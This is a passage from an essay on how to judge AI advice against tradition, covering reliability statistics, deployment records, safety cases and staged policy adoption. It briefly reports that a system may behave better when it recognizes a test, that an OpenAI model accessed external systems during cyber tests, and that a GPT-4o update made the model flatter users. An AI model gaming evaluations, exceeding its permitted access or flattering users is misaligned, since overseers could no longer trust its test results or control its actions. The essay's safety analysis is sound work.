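One drawback of waiting for slow harms to show is that the world may change first. Henrich told Patel that in models of cultural evolution, copying one's elders helps only at certain rates of environmental change. The environment has to change slowly enough that what parents know is still useful to their children. If it changes too slowly, natural selection could build the knowledge into the genes instead. Henrich thinks that a more variable climate two or three million years ago helped lead our ancestors to rely on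 culture.

Old knowledge can lose its value quickly when conditions change. If there is a 1% chance each year that conditions change enough to make a practice useless, a practice that worked 25 years ago has a 78% chance of still working. At 10% a year, that falls to 7%. These rates are made up, and real rates surely differ between subjects. Babies' lungs have not changed since 1956, but a rule about which trade offers a secure living might last only a decade.

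The case for traditions is weaker in fields that change quickly, which is the best reason to want an adviser that can take new facts into account. But fast change also limits how well anyone can test that adviser. If it takes thirty years to find out whether a savings plan works, the result will reflect an economy that no longer exists. An oracle's advice on such a question is therefore unlikely to be both up to date and thoroughly tested.

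Henrich recommends that modern people be cautious about abandoning tradition, because they may dismantle something that holds their society together. He says rituals seem to bind communities and help people control themselves, though as an atheist he might be tempted to call them stupid. Anyone who gives them up needs another way to get those benefits.

### Hanson's argument that modern customs are untested

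Robin Hanson thinks the trouble goes much further. He calls it *cultural drift*, meaning that customs now change with too little selection to keep them useful. In the interview *Robin Hanson on Cultural Evolution and Cultural Drift*, he compares cultural evolution to driving. A car stays on a winding road if the driver sees clearly, steers well and doesn't go too fast. Similarly, customs stay useful only if there are enough variants, bad ones fail, and neither the surroundings nor the customs change too quickly. Hanson thinks all four conditions have worsened since 1700.

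| Condition | Around 1700 | Today |
|---|---|---|
| Variety | Hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures, each with a thousand or so people | At most a few hundred national cultures, and an elite that is much the same everywhere |
| Selection | War, famine and disease soon removed communities with harmful customs | Cultures rarely die, and differences in birth rates take centuries to matter |
| Change in surroundings | The world economy doubled in about 1,000 years | It doubles in less than 20 |
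| Change in customs | Slow and mostly unnoticed | Fast, and often deliberate |

He worries about norms and laws that large groups have to share, such as those on marriage, schooling and family size. He doesn't include technology or business methods, which people can still vary freely and which competition still tests. People do try to improve those norms and laws, but he thinks reformers and youth movements rarely choose their causes by asking what will help a society last. He expects falling birth rates to shrink the population and then the economy. Innovation would slow, and over centuries, fast-growing religious groups such as the Amish would replace the present civilization, much as Christians took over Rome.

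The predicted collapse is the weakest part of the argument. In *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, written afterwards, the interviewer doubts that a smaller population would innovate so much less. Hanson relies on economic models, including one by Charles Jones, but Jones says his results are not a forecast. Robert Boyd argues that scientific institutions have made progress less dependent on the number of people. Hanson replies that Boyd probably doesn't know the relevant economics. Hanson accepts that cheap human-level AI could keep innovation going, but doubts it will arrive in time.

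Hanson could be right that many modern customs have had little testing even if he is wrong about the collapse. But this claim is also open to doubt, because his figures are rough and peasant villages that traded, intermarried and shared a religion were not hundreds of thousands of independent experiments. Henrich also points out that Japan adopted many Western institutions but made something new of them. Its law looks much like American law on paper, yet Japanese people tend to settle disputes through mediation instead of suing.

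Hanson's four conditions also leave out deliberate measurement. Researchers counted deaths, governments ran campaigns, and most parents stopped laying babies on their fronts within a few years. Modern societies can therefore correct some mistakes without a culture dying out, and much faster than selection between villages could. But researchers need cases to compare and an outcome they can count, and both are easier to find for a sleeping position than for a norm about marriage.

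Patel raised another objection with Henrich, which Patel credits to the researcher Stuart Armstrong. Democratic market economies have been discarding old customs for centuries, and this habit has worked well, so by the logic of Chesterton's fence, perhaps people should leave the habit alone. Henrich had no strong opinion, but he noted that early cities brought epidemics and that people could have prepared for them with some foresight. The habit's good record also comes largely from times when changes spread more slowly than a software update does, and it can't include harms that haven't appeared yet.

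Henrich agrees with Hanson that governments may get worse when war no longer removes the bad ones. His remedy is "domesticating the competition", which means letting institutions fail without their people dying, as when companies go bankrupt or voters dismiss governments. He suggests that new government departments should expire after a fixed time, so that they have to be rebuilt.

If Hanson is even partly right, it is unfair to compare an oracle's advice only with ancient practices such as cassava processing, because much of what people would otherwise follow is also new. A parent in 1960 who trusted Spock was relying on advice that was four years old and untested, and plenty of today's childcare and career advice is no older. Such advice is too new to have tradition's advantage over a chatbot's. But that doesn't make the chatbot any more reliable, and heavy use of a few AI systems could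 reduce variety and speed up change, both of which worry Hanson. *Considerations on Cultural Drift* also warns that AI might make cultural drift worse.

### Checks on speed

Before following an oracle's advice, people can ask what would happen if it were wrong and when they would be able to tell. If they could tell within days, they can try it and watch. If it would take twenty years, or if nobody knows, the advice should not reach everyone at once, and any plan to adopt it in stages has to settle how long to wait. Sometimes an early sign can shorten the wait. For example, a urine test can show that people are taking in too much cyanide before anyone loses the use of their legs.

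It also matters how long the provider will keep the same version in service. By April 2025, OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in less than a year. If an adviser changes every few months, no version lasts long enough for its slower harms to show, and each change complicates the statistics on its past performance. A hospital or a pension fund can ask for a contract that fixes the model, its system prompt and its other settings for a stated period. But a fixed version also keeps its mistakes. An adviser fixed in 1960, for example, might still be telling parents to lay babies on their fronts. The contract should therefore allow urgent corrections.

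Users need notice of every change. OpenAI didn't announce the flattering update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle. It has since promised to announce even subtle updates and to explain their known limitations. Users can also check for changes themselves by keeping a list of questions that matter to them, repeating those questions after every update and looking into any answer that has changed.

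Finally, someone should keep a dated record of important advice and who received it. OpenAI could restore the old GPT-4o in about a day without finding out who had acted on the new version's answers. If an assistant had given a dangerous dose for a child's medicine, restoring the old version would protect families who asked later, but someone would still have to warn those who had already written down the wrong dose.

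## Judging what a deployment record can prove

A dated record of an assistant's advice is more useful if somebody also writes down how the advice turned out. The result is a *deployment record*, meaning the observed successes and failures of an AI system in real use. Competition between villages took centuries to test a custom, whereas people can ask a popular assistant a billion questions in a week. Those billion uses are a better test for some kinds of failure than any custom ever had, but they are hardly a test for others.

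### The rule of three

Suppose an assistant has given *n* answers and none has failed. Its true failure rate could still be above zero. If each answer fails with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The higher *p* is, the less likely a clean record becomes, so we can rule out any *p* that would make this chance less than 5%. At the boundary,

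(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

If *n* answers contain no failures, we can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. The limit is about 1% after 300 answers and one in a million after 3 million. A single failure raises the limit to about 4.7/*n*.

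"95% confidence" here means that if the failure rate were above the limit, a record this clean would occur at most 5% of the time. It doesn't mean the assistant is 95% likely to be safe, because that probability also depends on what we knew about the assistant beforehand.

The rule assumes that the trials are independent, the failure rate stays constant and somebody notices every failure. Even when these assumptions hold, the results can be discouraging.

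### Limits that engineers found in software

Engineers faced this problem long before chatbots, because some software must almost never fail. For civil airliners, the most quoted target is fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked whether testing could show that a program meets such a target. In their analysis, for an observer who starts with no opinion about the failure rate and then sees *t*₀ hours without a failure, the chance of a further *t* hours without one is *t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*).

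So a program that has run for 1,000 hours without a failure has even odds of running another 1,000 without one, but only a 1% chance of running another 100,000. To get even odds of a billion more hours without failure, someone would first have to watch the program run without failure for a billion hours, or more than 114,000 years.

Repairing faults as they appear brings diminishing returns. In one military-style command and control system, the total running time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th and the 130th failure, but the expected time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Frequently triggered faults show up first, so programmers soon have only rarely triggered ones left to find. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini see no way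 to rule this out except to run the repaired program for a long time.

In the same year, Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to test flight software that should have a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. The expected wait for the first failure would be 1.14 million years with one copy running, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

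Butler and Finelli found one exception. If a system receives inputs rarely but testers can run each input quickly, a short test can cover centuries of use. For a system that receives one input a day and takes a tenth of a second to test, the testing time falls to 1.32 years. A developer can likewise put many years' worth of one person's questions to an AI oracle in an afternoon. But testers must also find out whether each output is correct, which they note often takes longer than producing it. For example, it may take decades to learn whether a pension plan that an oracle wrote in seconds was any good.

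Most advice doesn't have to meet an aviation standard. If a failure rate of one in 10,000 is acceptable and somebody can check the answers, 30,000 correct answers are enough.

### What driverless cars have shown

Driverless cars are a recent example of a learned system with a large record. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock calculated how far such cars would have to travel to show that they are safe. American drivers cause 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, driverless cars would need to travel 275 million miles without a death to show that their rate is no higher. That would take a fleet of 100 cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour.

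Comparing the cars with human drivers takes much longer when both have fatal crashes. If the cars' death rate were 20% lower, the test would need about 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of showing it, which would take the same fleet about 500 years. If the rate were only 5% lower, the test would need 215 billion miles. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that the cars' injury rate is no higher than that of human drivers.

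Google's test fleet had driven 1.3 million miles at the time. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. At the national rate, one would expect about three deaths over that distance. Even if there had been no deaths, the record would fall just short of Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles. The record is much stronger for injuries. Waymo calculates that human drivers would have had 841 more injury crashes over the same distance in the same cities. Its cars had about three crashes with a serious injury or death, compared with about 58 that Waymo would expect from human drivers.

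These are the company's own figures, though it bases them on public crash reports and publishes its methods. Independent evidence mostly agrees. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports on an Insurance Institute for Highway Safety study of about 50 million earlier miles. The institute found that the driverless cars had 68% fewer crashes of the kind that must be reported to police than human drivers did, but they did worse than people in Austin. Quartz (2026) adds that the cars drive only on city roads the company has already mapped, so the record doesn't show how they would perform on a mountain track.

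Waymo could build this record because crashes are visible at once, federal rules require it to report them, and it knows how far each car has driven. It can also compare its cars with human drivers on the same streets, adjusting the human figures because many drivers don't report minor injuries. Someone who wants a comparable record of an oracle's advice on diet or savings has to arrange for each of these.

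### Starting with some confidence

So far, the observer has begun with no opinion. If there are good reasons to expect a system to be safe, a shorter record might be enough. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) develops a cautious way of using such reasons, called *conservative Bayesian inference*.

An ordinary Bayesian analysis requires a probability for every possible failure rate. People rarely know enough to assign these probabilities, and when a record contains few or no failures, the ones they make up can determine the answer. Zhao and colleagues ask only for a partial belief, such as "I am 90% confident that the failure rate is no higher than *ε*". Many complete sets of probabilities are consistent with that belief, and their method uses the one that gives the least favourable conclusion.

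When there have been no failures, the worst case puts the good systems exactly at *ε* and the bad ones just above the rate *p* that we want to rule out. If *θ* is the initial confidence, the probability that the failure rate is acceptable is then at least

*θ*(1 − *ε*)ⁿ / [*θ*(1 − *ε*)ⁿ + (1 − *θ*)(1 − *p*)ⁿ]

For driverless cars, let *p* be the human death rate and *ε* a rate 100 times lower. The formula gives the number of miles without a death that would bring the final probability to 95%:

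| Initial confidence that the cars are 100 times safer | Miles needed |
|---|---|
| 90% | 69 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 10% | 477 million |

Good reasons for confidence can therefore save a lot of testing, and *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) concludes that they could make the testing feasible. But something has to justify the 90%. In a car, that might be a simple backup system that stops the vehicle safely and that engineers can verify by conventional methods, but an oracle that advises on raising children has no such backup.

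The developer's earlier successes could supply some confidence, but not much. Littlewood and Strigini use a standard formula in which *n* successes out of *n* attempts give the next attempt a success probability of (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). If a developer's last five models all turned out safe, the sixth would have a 6/7 chance of being safe, or about 86%. That estimate holds only if the sixth resembles the others, and nobody has a good measure of how similar two complex programs are.

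Researchers have also tried to carry evidence over from one version of a system to the next. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes work by Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, who use a system's safe operation before a change to argue that it is safe afterwards. Their argument assumes the change was an improvement. OpenAI believed each part of its April 2025 update to GPT-4o was an improvement, but together the parts made the model flatter users.

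### A billion uses of one model

Answers from one model aren't independent, because a flaw in the model can affect all of them. The loss of information is easy to calculate. If every pair of trials has a correlation *r*, and *σ*² is the variance of a single trial, the average of *n* trials has the variance

(*σ*²/*n*) × (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

The average of *m* independent trials has the variance *σ*²/*m*. If we set the two equal, we get the *effective sample size*, which is the number of independent trials that would be as informative:

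*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

This is the same formula by which three AI judges counted as 1.4 independent ones. With a correlation of only 0.01, a billion uses carry as much information as about 100 independent ones. Another billion would add almost nothing, because *m* can never exceed 1/*r*.

Ordinary differences between versions can produce a correlation of 0.01, which is easy to dismiss as too small to matter. Suppose a developer's versions fail on 1% of questions on average, and each version's rate typically differs from this by about a percentage point. Failures on two answers from the same version then have a correlation of about 0.01.

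In this example, a billion checked answers from one version would reveal that version's failure rate almost exactly. But as an estimate of the average failure rate across the developer's versions, they would be off by about a percentage point, as would 100 answers from 100 different versions. The effective sample size therefore matters most when people use a record to predict something new, such as how the next release will perform. The same applies to anything else that all the trials share. If a billion uses all took place in one year, for example, they would be a poor guide to performance in a different economy.

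Repeated questions cause a similar problem. If a million people ask an assistant how to store cooked rice and get the same answer, they test one piece of advice a million times, and the results reveal little about its advice on mushrooms. *AgentS4D* (2026), a test of the risks of AI agents, accounts for this. Many of its cases come from the same 76 source tasks. To estimate its margin of error, it repeatedly draws 76 tasks at random, allowing repeats, and keeps all the cases from each task together. Drawing single cases instead would treat related cases as independent and could make the results look more certain than they are.

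*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) covers another kind of dependence, in which one failure changes the chance that the next run will fail. This could happen in a long conversation, where an assistant may build on its own earlier mistake.

Traditions have the same weakness, because thirty villages that copied a custom from one another and depend on the same rains provide fewer than thirty independent tests of it.

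### Failures missing from the record

The rule of three also assumes that someone notices every failure. If people notice only a share *s* of failures, a record of *n* answers with no known failures puts the upper limit on the failure rate at about 3/(*sn*). For example, if the developer learns of one failure in 100, three million answers with no known failures support a limit of one in 10,000, not one in a million. If a harm takes twenty years to show, *s* is zero throughout the first year, and the formula gives no limit however many people use the system.

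A failure can also be missing from a deployment record because the conditions that cause it have not yet occurred. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of the Bell telephone switches in the United States, which reportedly met a requirement of no more than three minutes of downtime per year until a large outage on 15 January 1990. They also stress that a program is reliable only in a particular environment, and that engineers had no way to predict its reliability in one environment from its record in another.

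One response is to keep a separate record for each kind of situation. *CUBICS* (2026) does this for the safety of machine-learning components, after arguing that mileage alone cannot establish the rate of rare catastrophes. Suppose an assistant has answered a million medical questions without a failure, and 10,000 of them concerned rare combinations of drugs. The upper limit on the failure rate is about one in 330,000 for a typical question, but about one in 3,300 for a question about a rare combination.

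Test results can also be misleading, since a system that recognizes a test may behave better during it than in ordinary use.

### A custom and an assistant compared

Two hypothetical cases show how these limits affect the two kinds of evidence. In the first, thirty villages have kept a custom for 500 years, and 200 people in each village follow it once a year, which makes 3 million uses. In the second, an AI assistant has given one piece of advice to each of a billion people around the world in the past year.

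| What might go wrong | The custom | The assistant | Stronger record |
|---|---|---|---|
| A common error harms one user in 1,000 within days | About 3,000 people harmed over 500 years, and perhaps nobody counted them | About a million people harmed in one year | The assistant's, if someone collects the outcomes |
| A harm takes twenty years to show | 96% of uses are old enough to have shown it | No use is old enough | The custom's, if people could trace the harm |
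| A shock strikes the whole world once a century | About five shocks, and a 99% chance of at least one | A 1% chance of one | The custom's |
| A shock strikes each region once a century | About five shocks, if the villages share one region | About two, if the users live in 200 regions | The custom's, for now |

The assistant's advantage in the first row is large. With a million cases, researchers could find out which users were harmed and why, and the developer could correct the advice within the year. Villagers would see about six cases a year among 6,000 people and might easily attribute them to bad luck.

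The custom does better in the second row, but its advantage depends on people connecting a harm with its cause. The Fore had far more than twenty years of experience with their funerals and still blamed sorcery for kuru. The custom may also survive a slow harm that is mild, since long survival is mainly evidence that a practice isn't disastrous.

Even the custom's record on shocks provides little evidence. If it came through five droughts unharmed, solving (1 − *p*)⁵ = 0.05 gives a 95% upper limit of 45% on its failure rate per drought, so it might still have nearly an even chance of failing in the next one. After two droughts, the limit would be 78%.

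The last row could change within a few years. In this example, a worldwide assistant goes through about two regional droughts, floods or bank failures a year. If the version stayed the same and somebody recorded how its advice worked in each, its record would pass the villages' five in the third year. It would still include hardly any shocks that affect every region together, and these matter most for survivability.

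### The best case for AI records

A defender of AI advice could argue that the table rates the assistant too low, because people can examine its record instead of only waiting for failures. A company can log each question, the answer and the exact version that gave it, while a cook can't look up how her great-grandmother prepared the roots on a particular day. But the logs don't show what people did next, so someone has to ask them or link the logs to other records.

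Developers can also give one version to a random half of users and another to the rest, then compare the outcomes. With about 1.6 million people in each group, they would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in some harm from 1.0 to 1.1 cases per 1,000. Random assignment also avoids the "healthy adopter" effect, which helped hide the danger of laying babies on their fronts.

Simulation can supply conditions that real use hasn't yet provided. By 2020, according to Zhao and colleagues, Waymo had simulated more than 10 billion miles, 500 times as many as it had driven on public roads. A developer could ask an oracle for farming advice in a thousand simulated droughts. But the simulated crops would respond only as the programmers expected, so a simulation of Bali that left out pests would have favoured continuous planting.

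Past data offer the best way to test for harms that appear slowly. Testers could give an AI pension adviser only the information that was available in 1990, ask it to recommend a plan, and check how that plan would have performed by 2020. They could then review thirty years of outcomes in an afternoon. But a model that has read about the later financial crises isn't predicting them, so testers need a model trained only on text from 1990 or earlier, or records that no model has seen. The results may still not hold for the next thirty years, which could differ from the last.

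Together, these methods could make an AI's record much better than a tradition's for harms that people can measure. But people would still have to wait to detect a new kind of harm that takes decades to appear and has no counterpart in past data.

### Safety cases

If no single record is enough, developers have to combine several kinds of evidence. One established way is a *safety case*, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases, and researchers are now debating how to write them for the most advanced AI systems.

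Waymo uses the methods in its safety case to decide whether its cars are ready, and treats crash statistics as confirmation afterwards. In a safety case for an AI oracle, the claim might be that an assistant is safe enough to advise adults on common minor illnesses. Whoever makes that claim would have to support it with test results, a deployment record and an account of what happens when the assistant is wrong. They would also have to list their assumptions, such as that users are adults and that the model hasn't changed.

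Littlewood and Strigini deal with those assumptions by estimating the chance that each one is false and supposing, to be careful, that the system fails whenever one is. If a record supports a failure rate of one in a million as long as conditions stay the same, and there is a 2% chance that they have changed, the cautious estimate of the failure rate is about 2%. Another billion successful uses under the old conditions would hardly reduce that estimate, so the developer would do better to find out whether conditions have changed.

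eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that an unreleased OpenAI model accessed external systems during internal cyber tests. In August 2026, OpenAI said it was tightening the isolation, network access and permissions of its research systems. It also paused its largest planned reinforcement-learning run while it strengthened its safeguards. Any safety case that assumed the old isolation was sufficient would have needed revising, however many earlier tests had gone well.

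A tidy argument in a safety case can also hide weak evidence. The people who write the case usually want to release the product, and they choose which assumptions to mention. Engineering standards don't fully solve this. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the international standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for the most critical software, yet recognizes that such testing can hardly ever demonstrate extremely high reliability. Under more modest guidelines for British nuclear power in the early 1990s, designers could never assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands. If a plant needed to be safer than that, they had to add protection that did not depend on the software.

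### What a provider should state

Suppose a provider reports that its assistant answered 10 million questions about doses of children's medicine last year and that nobody reported an injury. The rule of three seems to put the risk below one in 3.3 million. Before a hospital accepts that figure, it should ask the provider to state the following:

1. Which version gave the answers. If four versions gave equal shares, the current one has 2.5 million answers behind it, and the limit rises to one in 830,000.
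2. How the provider would have heard of an injury. If only one injured family in 100 would have complained, the limit rises to about one in 8,300.
3. Which kinds of case the record covers. If 1% of the questions concerned babies under three months old, the limit for those babies is about one in 80.
4. How many of the questions were really different. Thousands of parents may have asked about the same syrup for a child of the same weight.
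5. How long anyone followed the children. A record that ends after a week can't include liver damage that doctors find a year later.
6. What happened to similar children whose parents asked a pharmacist or read the label. Without this comparison, the hospital can't tell whether the assistant made things better or worse.
7. What has changed since the record ended, including the model, its instructions, the medicines on sale and the people who ask.
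8. Who checked the figures, and whether they could see the cases that the provider left out.

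## Adopting AI recommendations in stages

A hospital that gets poor answers to these questions can still gather its own evidence by trying the advice on one ward first. *Staged adoption* means following a recommendation in a few places, then extending it only after a set waiting time and a check. Fewer people then follow the advice before any harm can be seen, and the places still waiting provide a comparison.

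The philosopher Karl Popper defended gradual change of this kind in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), calling it "piecemeal social engineering" and contrasting it with plans to rebuild a whole society. If a government changes everything at once, nobody can tell which change caused which result, and officials with so much at stake tend to ignore complaints. Popper's argument requires that people can recognize bad results and are free to report them. They don't need to know why a reform works, so the argument also applies to advice from an AI oracle.

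### The steps, with an irrigation schedule as the example

Suppose an oracle recommends a new irrigation schedule for all 100 farming districts of a country, and nobody can fully follow its reasons. The agriculture ministry could proceed as follows:

1. Classify the advice by how easily people could go back and how long a harm would take to show. A failed harvest shows within a year, and farmers can return to the old schedule next season. Salt that builds up in the soil may take decades to ruin a field and is hard to remove.
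2. Choose a few varied sites. The ministry picks ten districts that include wet and dry land, rich and poor farmers, and different soils. It draws lots within each type, so that officials can't pick the districts most likely to succeed.
3. Keep comparison sites. The other 90 districts stay on the old schedule, and the ministry measures the same things there.
4. Write down the measures, the waiting time and the stopping rule before anyone starts. Here the ministry will count crop failures for three years and stop if the ten districts have four or more. Without a rule, supporters can always ask for one more year, much as a Yi client repeats a sacrifice until the signs are favourable.
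5. Extend, halt or undo. If the alarm doesn't sound, more districts adopt the schedule, and the ministry keeps counting. If it does, the ten districts go back to the old schedule, which is possible only if somebody has kept its records and equipment.

### What the wait costs and what it saves

Ten districts following the schedule for three years make 30 district-years, compared with 300 if every district adopted it at once. Staging therefore avoids 270 district-years of harm if the schedule is harmful, but gives up 270 district-years of benefit if it is good.

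Let *B* be the benefit of a good schedule per district-year, *H* the harm of a bad one and *p* the chance that it is bad. Assume for now that after three years the ministry will certainly recognize a bad schedule, and that the harm stops when farmers abandon it. Staging pays when the harm it can expect to avoid is greater than the benefit it can expect to forgo:

270 × *p* × *H* > 270 × (1 − *p*) × *B*

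which simplifies to

*p* > *B* / (*B* + *H*)

If the harm is ten times the benefit, the ministry should stage the schedule whenever the chance of harm exceeds 1/11, or about 9%. If harm and benefit are equal, it should stage it only when the schedule is more likely to be bad than good. Insisting on staging for low-stakes advice may therefore do more harm than good.

The ministry could also refuse the schedule. Over 20 years, a good schedule adopted in stages provides 1,730 district-years of benefit, while a bad one causes 30 district-years of harm before the ministry drops it. If each district-year of harm counts ten times as much as one of benefit, refusing is better than staging only when the chance of harm exceeds about 85%. Staging is the best of the three options when that chance is between 9% and 85%. This wide range helps because nobody is likely to know the chance of harm precisely.

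The economist Charles Manski has studied what to do when nobody can estimate that chance at all. In *Diversified Policy Choice with Partial Knowledge of Policy Effectiveness* (2009), he imagines a disease, x-pox, that infects everyone and kills anyone without effective treatment. One of two treatments works, but nobody knows which, and taking both is fatal. A health agency that gives everyone the same treatment will save either the whole community or no one. If it gives each treatment to half, exactly half will survive. Manski thinks one can reasonably argue for either policy. Splitting is better for survivability in that some people are certain to survive. The argument for splitting gets stronger if the disease arrives in two waves, because the early cases then reveal which treatment works.

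Manski's method is to choose the option with the smallest maximum *regret*, the gap between what happens and the best that could have happened. If a share *f* of districts adopts the irrigation schedule, the regret per district is (1 − *f*)*B* if the schedule is good and *fH* if it is bad. The larger of these is smallest when they are equal, at *f* = *B* / (*B* + *H*). If the harm is ten times the benefit, that is about nine districts in 100, so a trial in ten is close to what the method recommends. Manski's *Adaptive partial policy innovation* (2008) argues more generally that it is better to choose what share of cases gets something new than to decide yes or no, and that the share can change as evidence arrives. But someone still has to estimate *B* and *H*, and the worst harm an oracle's advice could do may be as hard to estimate as its likelihood.

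### How often a trial misses the harm

A real trial can mislead because, when failures are few, chance strongly affects the count. Suppose crops fail in 5% of district-years under the old schedule, and a bad new schedule would raise this to 15%. In 30 district-years, the ministry should expect 1.5 failures if the new schedule is harmless and 4.5 if it is bad. An alarm triggered by four or more failures would catch the bad schedule about 68% of the time and go off for a harmless one about 6% of the time.

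| Trial | Alarm sounds at | Chance of catching the harm | Chance of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 districts for 3 years | 3 failures | 85% | 19% |
| 10 districts for 3 years | 4 failures | 68% | 6% |
| 20 districts for 3 years, or 10 for 6 years | 7 failures | 82% | 3% |
| 30 districts for 3 years | 9 failures | 94% | 4% |

A lower threshold catches more harm but causes more false alarms, while a larger trial can improve both. Running the trial in twenty districts for three years provides as many district-years of data as running it in ten for six. But if the schedule is good, the larger trial forgoes 240 district-years of benefit, while the longer one forgoes 540. The longer trial is worth the extra loss only if the ministry is worried about harms that take more than three years to appear. Small harms are difficult to detect either way. If the schedule raised the failure rate from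 5% to 7%, the original trial would trigger an alarm only about 15% of the time.

These errors change the earlier calculation. Suppose that whenever the trial misses a bad schedule, all 100 districts adopt it and are harmed for three more years before the ministry notices. Suppose also that a false alarm makes the ministry give up a good schedule for the rest of the 20 years. Staging then prevents about 174 district-years of harm on average, instead of 270, and forgoes about 373 district-years of benefit. It becomes worthwhile when the chance of harm reaches about 18%, up from 9%. The ministry could lower this threshold by halting the schedule after an alarm and investigating before abandoning it for good.

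The percentages in the table also assume that each district-year is an independent test, but one drought can ruin crops in all ten districts. If a run of dry years raised failures to 15% everywhere, the alarm would sound 68% of the time even for a harmless schedule. Comparing the ten districts with the 90 waiting ones protects against blaming the schedule for the dry weather, because crops would be failing just as often in both groups.

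### Drawing lots for who goes first

Staged adoption resembles the *stepped-wedge trial* in medical research, in which every site eventually starts the treatment and researchers draw lots to decide when. For example, ten districts might adopt the schedule in the first year, 30 more in the fourth and the rest in the seventh. Brown and Lilford (2006) reviewed 12 such studies in *The stepped wedge trial design*. They say the design is particularly useful when people expect a treatment to do more good than harm, or when it can't reach every site at once.

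Hargreaves, Copas and colleagues (2015), in *Five questions to consider before conducting a stepped wedge trial*, are wary of the first of these reasons because researchers who have no real doubt about a treatment can't ethically justify making some sites wait just to measure its effect. An oracle's untested advice leaves plenty of doubt, so this objection rarely applies. But because of that doubt, a ministry shouldn't promise every district a place in the schedule, as a stepped-wedge trial normally does.

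Hargreaves and colleagues also explain how to read the results. Sites that have started can be compared with sites still waiting in the same period, so that a change in weather or prices isn't mistaken for an effect of the treatment. Comparing each site before and after it starts doesn't prevent this mistake. Once every site has started, no waiting sites remain for comparison. The gap between steps can be longer than the treatment takes to have an effect, so that each group's results are in before the next group starts. The design is demanding to run because staff have to repeat the training at every step and keep the waiting sites interested.

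Researchers don't always account for the similarity of people at the same site when calculating how large a trial needs to be. *Applications and implementation considerations for stepped-wedge designs in sub-Saharan Africa* examined 85 reports, of which 71 included this calculation and only 59 accounted for the similarity.

The Gambia's staged introduction of a hepatitis B vaccine is a well-documented success. The virus can cause liver cancer decades after infection. *Preventing primary liver cancer* (Montesano, 2011) describes how health workers introduced the vaccine for infants in one zone after another between 1986 and 1990. This produced two groups of about 60,000 children, one vaccinated and one not. At age nine, the vaccinated children were 94% less likely to carry the virus permanently.

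The researchers had expected the final results on cancer to take 30 to 35 years, but the government added the vaccine to its national programme as soon as the trial ended in 1990, according to *Hepatitis B serology testing and vaccination for Gambian healthcare workers*. *The Global Impact of Hepatitis B Vaccination on Hepatocellular Carcinoma* reports that the trial's effect on liver cancer was still unpublished in 2022. The decision still looks sound, because liver cancer became much rarer among children born in Taiwan after vaccination began there in 1984.

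The Gambian government could act early because doctors already knew that lasting infection leads to cancer, so they could use a blood test to check for infection instead of waiting thirty years to see who developed cancer. When nobody understands why a recommendation works, people can't be sure which early sign to measure. They may therefore need longer trials for opaque advice than for advice they understand.

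The Gambian trial also illustrates the harm of delay. About 10% of unvaccinated children became carriers. If there had been enough vaccine for everyone in 1986, it could have kept roughly 5,600 of the 60,000 who went without from becoming carriers.

### How governments misread their own trials

In federal countries, states can try different policies without anyone planning an experiment. The American judge Louis Brandeis wrote in 1932 that a state could serve as a laboratory without putting the rest of the country at risk. In China, which isn't federal, the central government has organized policy trials on an enormous scale, usually testing a policy in a few places before deciding whether to adopt it nationally. Many scholars credit this practice with much of the country's economic rise.

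Wang and Yang (2021), in *Policy Experimentation in China*, collected 633 of these experiments from 1980 to 2020 and found serious flaws in how the government learned from them. More than 80% took place in better-off areas. Local governments also spent almost 5% more on the policy area being tested, particularly where politicians hoped for promotion, and stopped this extra spending when the policy went national. The central government did not fully correct for either effect. A policy was more likely to become national if its test site happened to receive a windfall from land sales during the trial, although the windfall had nothing to do with the policy's merits. After the national rollout, places that resembled the test sites benefited substantially more than others.

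An irrigation trial could go wrong in the same way. If ambitious governors volunteer their districts and send in extra engineers, the schedule may succeed because of the engineers. The ministry can guard against this by choosing the sites at random and keeping budgets and staff at the level it could afford in all 100 districts. Wang and Yang also note that officials rarely cancel a failed experiment openly. The experiment stops spreading, so other places may never learn what went wrong.

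Selection of this kind may be less severe in federal countries. DellaVigna and Kim, cited by Wang and Yang, found only limited signs of it among the American states that lead in adopting new policies. Staged adoption also requires local governments to be free to set different policies. *Laboratories of Autocracy* (Luo, Wang and Yang 2026) finds that tighter central control in China since 2013 has reduced local adaptation of policies, often at an economic cost.

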